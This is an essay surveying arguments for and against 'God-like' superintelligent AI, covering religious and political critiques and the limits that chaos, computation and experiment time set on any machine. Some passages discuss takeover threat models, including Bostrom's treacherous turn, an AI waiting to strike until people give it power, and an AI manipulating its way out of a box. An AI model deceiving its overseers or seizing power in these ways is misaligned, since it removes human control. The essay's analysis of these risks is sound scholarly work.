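In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED*, listed five assumptions behind the fear that a superhuman AI will soon take over, and answered them with five counterclaims. Because he found no evidence for the assumptions, he concluded that the fear was closer to a religious belief.

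| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can imitate human thinking |
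| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly is right that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which most people couldn't do, but that memory gives it no control over what happens to the oak trees. If a machine were better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and everything else that decides who gets their way, we wouldn't need a single scale of intelligence to compare it with us.

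His second counterclaim is that engineering trade-offs would make a do-everything mind lose to specialists, just as a Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none of them very well. But such trade-offs hold between designs with similar resources. A modern laptop does everything a 1970s pocket calculator did, and faster. A general machine could also use specialised programs when it needed them, as people do.

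Kelly thinks that only something very similar to living brain tissue could think much like a person at a useful speed, and that making such tissue would cost more than having a baby. He therefore expects silicon machines to have alien minds. This is not very reassuring, because a God-like AI wouldn't have to think as we do. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence partly because they also expect its mind to be alien.

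Kelly points out that no physical quantity seems to be infinite, and asks why human intelligence might not already be the maximum. But we can know that a limit exists without knowing how near it is. Temperature, Kelly's own example, has a limit, yet a human body is at 37 degrees Celsius while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million.

His last counterclaim, against what he calls "thinkism", is the most convincing. Thinkism is the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because experiments on living cells take months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure every disease in its first week. But taking power may not require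 new science (in Jones's novel, Colossus rules with missiles that people had already built), so it is a weaker reason to think people would stay in charge.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case that AI will remain one technology among others is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think that AI, though "normal" in this sense, could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, and think people can stay in control.

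Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid arguing about how intelligent a machine could become, because they think the word "intelligent" confuses *capability*, which is what a system can do, with *power*, which is the ability to change its surroundings. Two copies of the same program, one answering customers' billing questions and the other controlling a power station, are equally capable, but only the second could cause a blackout. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say this distinction rebuts the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

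Narayanan developed the point in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He argues that someone from the ancient past would find us superintelligent because we have learned more and have better tools, although our brains are no better than theirs. He counts AI as one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. He hopes that people working with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone, and calls this "co-superintelligence".

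People working with AI might not stay ahead of AI working alone. For some years, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs are so good that a human partner adds almost nothing. Capability can also bring power, as it would for an adviser whom people always obey. People may also give AI power deliberately, for instance because a company run by AI makes more money.

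Narayanan accepts that this last danger is real. He says a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned. He says preventing it will take hard political work and that success isn't guaranteed. His claim that people will remain in control is therefore partly a forecast and partly something he is campaigning for.

### Why adoption is slow

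Narayanan describes four stages between a new technique and its full effect on society:

1. Researchers improve the underlying methods, such as language models.
2. Companies build products with them, such as coding assistants.
3. Early users try the products and learn what works.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology.

He thinks the fourth stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering. Early factories had one enormous steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with electric power gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganise factories around the assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

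AI also makes mistakes unpredictably. An agent that gets 70 per cent of its tasks right might succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. If a job then required five such tasks in a row, the agent would complete it only about 17 per cent of the time. Narayanan reports that the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes consistency and detecting when they have failed, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

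Even a perfectly reliable machine might save less work than people expect. Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code is about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, installing and maintaining it. If AI did all the coding instantly, the job would still take about two-thirds as long.

This is good evidence against forecasts that the next model will put everyone out of work. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover, because a machine that acts without permission doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that human criminals can use AI to do harm without going through the slow process of adoption, and the same would be true of an AI with harmful goals.

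Slow adoption also doesn't stop AI companies from using AI to do AI research, which is the route Good described. Narayanan's answer is that people confuse four achievements:

- AI that improves itself
- AI with humanlike abilities
- AI that transforms the economy
- Superintelligence

He says none of them implies any of the others. A company could claim to have self-improving AI when its model had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept those that worked. Replacing the creativity of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would be far harder. He expects machines to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and creativity is very hard to check. Superintelligence would also face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as medical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

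He is right that these achievements are separate, but one can make another much more likely without guaranteeing it, just as smoking makes lung cancer much more likely. For example, an AI that was good only at speeding up research might help people discover how to make it creative.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do about risk

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asked whether AI was normal at all, and concluded that its risks could justify extraordinary government action, such as forbidding companies to sell some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

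They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, puts the burden on companies instead of on those who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. They think a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands would soon have all three.

They mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of the bomb, at enormous cost, because it needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. They think AI has no equivalent barrier, because the main techniques are public and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions can therefore delay the spread of AI a little, but one discovery that made models cheaper to train could make the restrictions ineffective.

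Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before criminals do. They could also require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have been better than humans at finding some software flaws for years, and that defenders have mostly benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems.

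They accept that this will involve some pain. They think AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as happened when computer worms were new and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs.

Resilience is a sensible response to attacks that people can recover from. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but nobody could restore human control after a machine had taken it permanently. Preferring resilience therefore assumes that such a machine is unlikely or far away. Someone less sure could support both approaches, since better-defended hospitals are useful even if governments also restrict the most powerful models. A review on the legal website Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not a reason to oppose laws on harms that AI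 already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Have they changed their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis in 2026, though Narayanan adds a condition. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay. It said that people who had come to favor the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it, since a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. In Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as a possible cause.

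The condition matters because people who expect an intelligence explosion predict exactly this kind of discontinuity. They could agree with everything Narayanan says about electric factories and still think the exception will arrive soon. He doubts that self-improvement would have sudden effects, but his condition leaves that question to be settled by evidence about AI research. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an essay the pair published in August 2026, describes early evidence from two case studies, which is too little to show how long that will remain true.

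### Heaven, blessings and a church

The other argument, that the idea is really religion, has a scholarly version. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil, de Garis and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same four elements in both:

- The world divides into good and bad, which in the AI books means mind and machine against the weak and mortal body.
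- People feel trapped on the wrong side of this division.
- A completely new world will soon replace the present one.
- Those who live in it will have purified bodies, or in the AI version will live on as software.

Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win money and prestige. These promises are still easy to find. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs a broken world, lengthens human life and eventually frees the mind from the body.

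Kurzweil's predictions do resemble religious ones, which is a good reason to check whether they rest on hope rather than evidence. But the resemblance isn't evidence that he is wrong, because anyone who predicts the end of death will sound rather like others who have. The comparison fits some other arguments much less well. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, for example, doesn't involve heaven, salvation or a purified body.

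In a 2020 paper, the anthropologist Beth Singler examined fewer than 200 tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" to study how ordinary people talk about machines in religious terms. People used the phrase when a website recommended something they liked, spread their posts widely or offered them paid work, and one traveller used it after getting a whole row of seats on a long flight. Many of the tweets were partly jokes, but Singler argued that people were treating the hidden system behind their good luck much as they would treat a god. She took this as evidence against the common belief that technology makes people less religious.

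We can't estimate how many people think this way from a small set of tweets chosen because they contain a phrase. The tweets do show that people will use the language of gods for software that nobody considers superintelligent. We therefore can't infer from reverent talk about a machine that it is especially powerful, or that it is weak.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". In 2017 he told *WIRED* that he could think of no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. The church never held regular services. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights charity, and announced in 2023 that he was bringing it back. His example shows that belief in God-like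 AI can be religious, but most people who expect such a machine want to control or prevent it.

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, worries that many people might come to treat a superintelligence as a god without joining any church. He compares God's unlimited power to the machine's enormous computing ability, God's knowledge of everything to its access to the world's data, and God's presence everywhere to the internet. He stresses that the machine wouldn't really have unlimited power, but people might still think it infallible and stop questioning its decisions, just as nobody checks the multiplication of a one-dollar calculator. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy".

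People trust calculators because they have checked them for decades, and they would be wrong to extend that trust from sums to moral decisions. But Uyar's argument doesn't show that God-like AI is a myth in any reassuring sense, because if billions of people obeyed a machine they wrongly thought infallible, it would be just as hard to overrule as one that deserved their trust.

### Can anyone define a God-like AI into existence?

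In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares many arguments about AGI to an argument for God's existence by Anselm, an eleventh-century monk. Anselm defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. A God who exists is greater than one who exists only in someone's mind, so Anselm concluded that God must exist. Evans thinks people use a similar trick when they define AGI as a new form of life equal to us in every way, then presume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any control. In his view, AGI described this way sounds dangerous only because the danger was assumed at the start.

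The phrase "God-like AI" makes it easy to mistake a definition for evidence that such a machine is possible. If it means a machine that people couldn't overrule, then a God-like AI is impossible to overrule by definition, whether or not anyone can build one. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine has the same weakness, since it implies that the machine can design better machines but not that one exists.

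Evans's objection doesn't defeat arguments whose premises could turn out false. For example, whether engineers can choose an AI's goals depends on how training works, not on a definition. An idea also doesn't become less likely because someone defined it before anyone could build it. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction without knowing of any element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom four years later.

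Evans would probably accept this, because his main point is that nobody knows. The engineers of the Apollo programme could calculate how much fuel a rocket needed to reach the Moon, but AI researchers have no theory for calculating how far away AGI is or how much computing power it would take. He adds that surveying them can't turn their uncertainty into knowledge, any more than a poll of theologians would settle the nature of God. This is a fair warning against treating the survey figures as measurements. But a researcher who says there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster isn't claiming to know, and uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to expose ourselves to it. Evans expects AI to become "just" more software, and says he prefers this answer.

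### Who gains from the prophecy?

Some critics think the idea of God-like AI spreads because it serves the people who promote it. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. The movements share the hope that technology will produce vastly improved beings and a magnificent future. Gebru and Torres link this hope to the eugenicists of the twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that this hope leads wealthy people to fund AGI while others suffer the harms.

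That history may explain who pays for the research, but we can't use it to predict whether the research will succeed. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, and their methods still work. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no specific job, so nobody can test it properly. This is a good objection to building AGI. It is also close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, although Gebru and Torres reject their account of the danger.

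James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the political argument most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. He writes that the "loudest prophets" of superintelligence are the people building it. He argues that by warning of catastrophe while racing ahead, they present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to handle the technology, which attracts investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. His example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and he soon returned to OpenAI. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was profit and never saving humanity.

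O'Sullivan also explains how predictions of AGI could help to fulfil themselves. An arrival date 5 to 20 years away is near enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability. The money then draws researchers away from other kinds of AI, which makes progress towards AGI more likely. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". If the machines fail, he expects the public to pay much of the bill for data centres.

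Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI, closely fits O'Sullivan's description. In May 2026, he wrote in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that slowing the technology would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that without global coordination its development would continue at "breakneck" speed.

Yet many people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. Turing, Good and Vinge wrote long before any AGI company existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prohibit the product. Companies have also held back models in 2026. Meta, by Wang's account, delayed Muse for months on safety grounds. A delay might help a company's reputation, but it also means losing customers to rivals, so profit doesn't fully explain these delays.

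People can be suspicious of the sceptics' motives too. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be right, but people can want something to be true whether or not it is, so this isn't evidence for or against the essay's claims.

O'Sullivan's more practical complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators traumatized by images of abuse. These harms deserve attention whatever happens with superintelligence. But his own example of the European Union's AI Act shows that one law can address both present harms and future risks.

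In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public opinion. O'Sullivan could still be right about governments, because officials have limited time and money.

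He doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible. He says that his proposals don't depend on whether it arrives, and someone who thought a God-like AI was five years away could support all of them. They include citizens' assemblies, a duty on developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and even international limits on the most dangerous AI research.

### What the word "God" assumes

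These critics haven't shown that God-like AI is impossible, but they are right to be suspicious of the word "God". People raised among religions with a single, perfect God whose will is certain to prevail can easily assume that a God-like AI would share all three qualities, without noticing that they need an argument for each.

Anthropic's old slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" implies a single AI. But companies already run many copies of a model for different customers, and several companies are competing to build the best one. The psychologist Robert West, in *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable* (2024), expects "quite a few" godlike AIs. He asks whether they will resemble Kali, the destroyer, or Thor, the protector, both from religions with many gods. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the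 economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. Several powerful machines might restrain one another or join forces against us, and calling them God doesn't help us predict which.

Uyar describes a case in which people assume a machine is perfect. The machine has eradicated several diseases and is managing a terrible pandemic when it proposes sacrificing a small group of people to save millions. Many people might agree because it has been right before. But its record in curing diseases is only weak evidence that it has predicted this pandemic correctly, and hardly any evidence that the sacrifice is justified. Pessimists can make the same mistake when they assume that a hostile machine's first plan would have no flaws.

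Clark's warning is conditional, although it can sound like a claim of inevitability. He says development continues "in the absence of a coordinated, global slowdown". Governments could coordinate a slowdown if they chose to, and AI companies could help or hinder them, whereas a believer might think that nobody can delay the coming of God. Clark helps to run one of those companies, so he is partly responsible for what he calls the current situation.

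## How much could any machine know and do?

A God-like AI is possible only if a machine could do far better than people at the things that determine who gets their way. A task's *headroom* is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show how much headroom varies. Noughts and crosses has almost none, because most children learn to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and the best program has been better than the best human since 1997. Pinball also has little, because no player can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Even a perfect player would have to rely on quick reactions and keep the ball away from the most unpredictable parts of the table.

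Winning an election, running a company or curing a disease probably resembles chess in some ways and pinball in others. People who expect a God-like AI tend to think the important parts resemble chess. Many sceptics think the important parts resemble pinball, or that the machine would spend most of its time waiting for something to happen.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways in which a machine could far surpass us:

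- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together greatly outperform any existing organisation.
- A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is also much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

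More speed or more copies can't always replace better thinking. A chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster would still not discover calculus, and neither would a million chimpanzees working together. But Bostrom thought that an AI system with an advantage in speed, numbers or quality of thought could eventually develop the other two, since a fast enough team of human-level engineers could spend what felt to them like centuries designing a better mind.

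He also thought the hardware favours machines. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

This doesn't mean a computer thinks 10 million times faster than a person, because billions of neurons work at once and each can combine thousands of signals. A processor may need an enormous number of cycles to do what a brain does in one step. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power needed to imitate a brain that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second, depending mainly on how much of the brain's detail matters. These estimates differ too much for anyone to convert processor speed into thinking speed.

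Physics allows a machine to do vastly more computing than we do. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum computing speed of one kilogram of matter. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ operations a second, so Lloyd's kilogram could do about 5 trillion trillion times as many.

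Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would have to turn all its mass into energy and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd's calculation, like Kurzweil's, counts operations regardless of what they achieve. It shows that physical limits on computing power won't keep machines below human intelligence, but we can't use it to work out how intelligent any machine would be.

### Why nobody can predict a game of pinball

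In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and where everything was at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, including the future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos makes such certainty impossible in practice. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a prediction from almost perfect measurements soon becomes useless.

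Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out how soon. In his simplified game, a ball moves without friction between three identical round disks at the corners of a triangle. The player tries to keep it bouncing there for as long as possible. Suppose two balls set off side by side in the same direction, a tiny distance *d* apart, and hit the same disk:

1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at slightly different angles. If its radius is *R*, the angles differ by at least *d*/*R*.
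2. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived. This doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2*d*/*R* apart.
3. They travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk. By then the gap between them has grown to at least 2*Ld*/*R*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the gap by at least 2*L*/*R*. Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 centimetres that are 5 centimetres apart, so the gap grows by a factor of at least (2 × 5)/2 = 5 each time.

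Suppose the uncertainty about where a single ball starts is only the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After eight bounces the uncertainty is only about 0.04 millimetres. After ten it is 1 millimetre, and after twelve it is 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can then tell whether a ball that should hit the middle of the next disk will hit it at all.

A cleverer player can't do much about this. Someone who measured the ball's position to within a millimetre would lose track of it after two bounces, because the uncertainty would grow from 1 millimetre to 5 and then 25. A machine that measured it to within an atom's width would be 10 million times more precise, but it could track the ball for only ten more bounces. Even greater precision wouldn't help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity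 less certain.

The weather is chaotic too. According to Heninger and Johnson, forecasts from simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when the usual weather for that time of year is a better guide. Better instruments would extend the forecast, but with the same diminishing returns as in pinball.

People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though not always. According to AI Impacts, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This would rule out manipulating someone by testing thousands of sentences on a perfect simulation of them and then saying the one that worked.

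AI Impacts also uses chaos to dismiss a type of story about escaping AIs. In such a story, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that chain, because some link would almost certainly depend on something chaotic.

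### Problems that stay hard for any computer

Mathematics also limits what any machine could know. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. A God-like AI would therefore have no method for checking what every possible successor would do, although it could choose to build only successors it knew how to check.

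Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose you want to load a lorry as fully as possible by checking every combination of *n* parcels. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra parcel doubles the work. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second could deal with 84 parcels in a year. If Lloyd's kilogram could check one combination per operation, it would be about 500 million trillion trillion times faster, but could deal with only 193 parcels in the same time.

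Nobody loads a lorry this way. Putting the big parcels in first usually gets close to the best result in a few minutes. These proofs show limits on what a machine could do perfectly or in every case, but people have always managed without perfect solutions.

### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger himself points out that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They do this over and over, avoiding the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic.

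A machine could do the same on a larger scale. A sailor can't predict every gust between Southampton and New York, but can still reach New York by adjusting the sails whenever the wind changes. Engineers can even make some chaotic systems predictable. A pendulum with a joint in the middle normally swings about wildly, but if you shake its pivot up and down fast enough, both halves will stand upright.

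However, the machine would have to keep adjusting its plans. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to change the plan every day as new uncertainties grew. Other people may also be working toward a different outcome, and their interference would be harder to handle than natural forces.

Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. A casino can't predict where the ball will land on the next roulette spin, but it can accurately predict how much money it will make from a million spins. Similarly, a machine might be unable to predict how you will vote but still predict which advertisement would win over 2 per cent of the voters in your town. This doesn't always work, because in some systems the statistics change chaotically too.

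A machine also only needs to outdo people, who face the same limits. If one army can forecast the weather nine days ahead and its enemy only five, the first has an advantage even though neither can forecast a month ahead. Arguments from chaos go too far if they imply that nobody can carry out an ambitious plan in an unpredictable world. The people who planned the Moon landing couldn't forecast the launch-day weather a month ahead, so they made a plan that allowed them to wait.

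These replies seem right to me as far as takeover is concerned. 

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long, delicate chain of events, but not plans that a machine can correct as it goes.

### Does intelligence help less with long-range plans?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over people the further ahead it had to plan. According to AI Impacts, they think extra intelligence helps a lot with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, but that everyone has to rely on rules of thumb for long-term goals. A human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work could then compete with a superintelligent one.

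Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. Their evidence is that doctors, lawyers and economists in Sweden have higher average cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

AI Impacts suggests another explanation. Chief executives also need qualities such as charisma, and if companies have to trade these off against intelligence, they will choose leaders who aren't the cleverest people available. A more intelligent planner could also still be better at finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them, since both are difficult. AI Impacts concludes that the machine's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not close to zero. The Swedish figures compare only humans, so we can't tell from them how something far outside the human range would do.

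A small advantage can matter a great deal over many decisions. Suppose a machine competes with a human rival over 1,000 separate decisions and has a 52 per cent chance of winning each one. It has about an 89 per cent chance of winning more than half of them. But if everything depends on a single decision, such as whether to start a war, its chance is only 52 per cent. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore more convincing for rare, momentous choices than for the thousands of small ones that make up most of the work of running a business.

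### AlphaZero without its queen

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use chess to argue that even overwhelming intelligence has limits. AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and within a day was better than the best existing program. They call it godlike at chess, and would bet their life savings that it could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

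But they conclude that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". They estimate that a single grandmaster would easily beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. They base this on Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength. AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500 and a grandmaster's about 2,500. A pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so losing a queen should reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500. The grandmaster would then lead by 1,000 points and should score more than 99 per cent.

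The estimate probably understates what machines can do. AlphaZero learned from games between equal sides and chose its moves as if its opponent would play as well as it did. Programmers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, to play without a queen. These versions beat many strong amateurs in fast games by creating positions that people tend to misplay. A machine that exploits its opponent's weaknesses can overcome a bigger handicap than its rating suggests.

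Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are still right that a big enough disadvantage defeats any amount of skill. No chess program with only a king could beat a competent player. A superintelligence might be similarly weak at first, because people own the factories, the weapons and the power stations. But unlike a chess player, it might be able to delay the conflict until people had given it substantial power, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

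They also argue that a superintelligence's methods would be familiar. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries, and experts can usually see the point of its moves. They expect that a superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their supplies, much as a management consultant would.

In Go, AlphaGo Zero, which also learned only from its own games, overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how it discovered the standard corner openings that human players study, then developed strategies beyond traditional Go knowledge. People had played Go for more than 2,000 years without finding those strategies. A machine might have even more to discover in a field such as cell biology, which people have studied for a much shorter time.

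### If thought became 100 times faster

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" was that many problems need experiments as well as thought. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a team takes five years to develop a new battery and spends 80 per cent of that time thinking and 20 per cent testing. If a machine does the thinking 100 times faster, the four years of thought shrink to about 15 days, but the year of testing stays the same. The project now takes a year and 15 days, so it goes 4.8 times faster:

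1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8

Even if thinking took no time, the project would still need its year of testing, so it could never go more than 5 times faster.

The result depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure. If the team spent half its time thinking, the project would go only about twice as fast. If it spent 99 per cent of its time thinking, as a mathematician might, the project would go about 50 times faster. A machine could therefore transform mathematics in a few years, while clinical trials would still slow progress in medicine.

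The example also assumes that a cleverer team would run the same tests, but a superintelligence might need only half of them. With half the testing and thought 100 times faster, the project would take 0.1 + 0.008 = 0.108 of the original time, or about 9 times less. Better thinking can therefore raise the limit, but nobody knows how many of today's experiments a superintelligence would still need.

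### Can a machine avoid waiting?

A machine could test its ideas in a simulation. AlphaZero played 44 million simulated games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. This worked because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and determine immediately who has won. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that self-play helps only where competition between two agents produces the information the system needs. For example, a program can't discover how a new drug affects the liver by playing against itself.

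Driving lies in between. Companies train self-driving cars partly in simulators, but as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note, a simulator is only as good as its model of reality, and working out what happens on real roads is a large part of the problem. When their paper came out in 2023, Waymo had been working on self-driving cars for 14 years. It now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only after collecting extensive experience on real roads. A simulator saves the most time when scientists already understand the subject well, so it is least useful for entirely new discoveries.

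A machine could also run many experiments at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe an AI chef learning to make soufflés. If each soufflé takes an hour and the chef improves the recipe after every one, 100 soufflés take 100 hours. With ten ovens, the chef would need ten hours but would have nine chances to learn from earlier results instead of 99. With 100 ovens, it would finish in an hour but couldn't learn from earlier results, so it might make the same mistake 100 times. Parallel experiments help a lot when the chef wants to compare 100 known recipes, but much less when each new idea depends on the last result.

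Building things takes time too. A new chip factory takes three to five years, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The chip shortage that began in 2020 cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in sales in a single year. Anyone who could have made more chips would have earned a fortune, yet the industry needed over three years to catch up. Delivering one of its most advanced chipmaking machines takes 40 freight containers, 20 lorries and three cargo planes.

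But human building times aren't physical limits. In the Second World War, American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to 42. Governments wanted the ships badly enough to pay for them and reorganise the work. A machine with plenty of robots might cut the time needed to build a chip factory by a similar proportion, although concrete would still need time to set.

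A machine whose plans involve people would also have to wait for them to react. It might write a perfect speech in a second, but voters would still take time to hear it, discuss it and go to the polls. The machine's opponents could use that time to respond. But people can also react very quickly, as in a bank run, so these delays are less dependable than the time a cell takes to grow.

### Which results would show a ceiling?

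A machine that does badly at a task today might have reached the limit of what any machine could do, or it might not be very good yet. To tell which, we need to see what happens as machines improve. If much better machines all get stuck at the same imperfect level, that suggests a limit, but if they pass the best people and keep improving, the earlier machine had not reached one.

| Field | Evidence of a low ceiling | Evidence of headroom |
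|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New models keep failing on the same open problems, however long they work | Models solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades |
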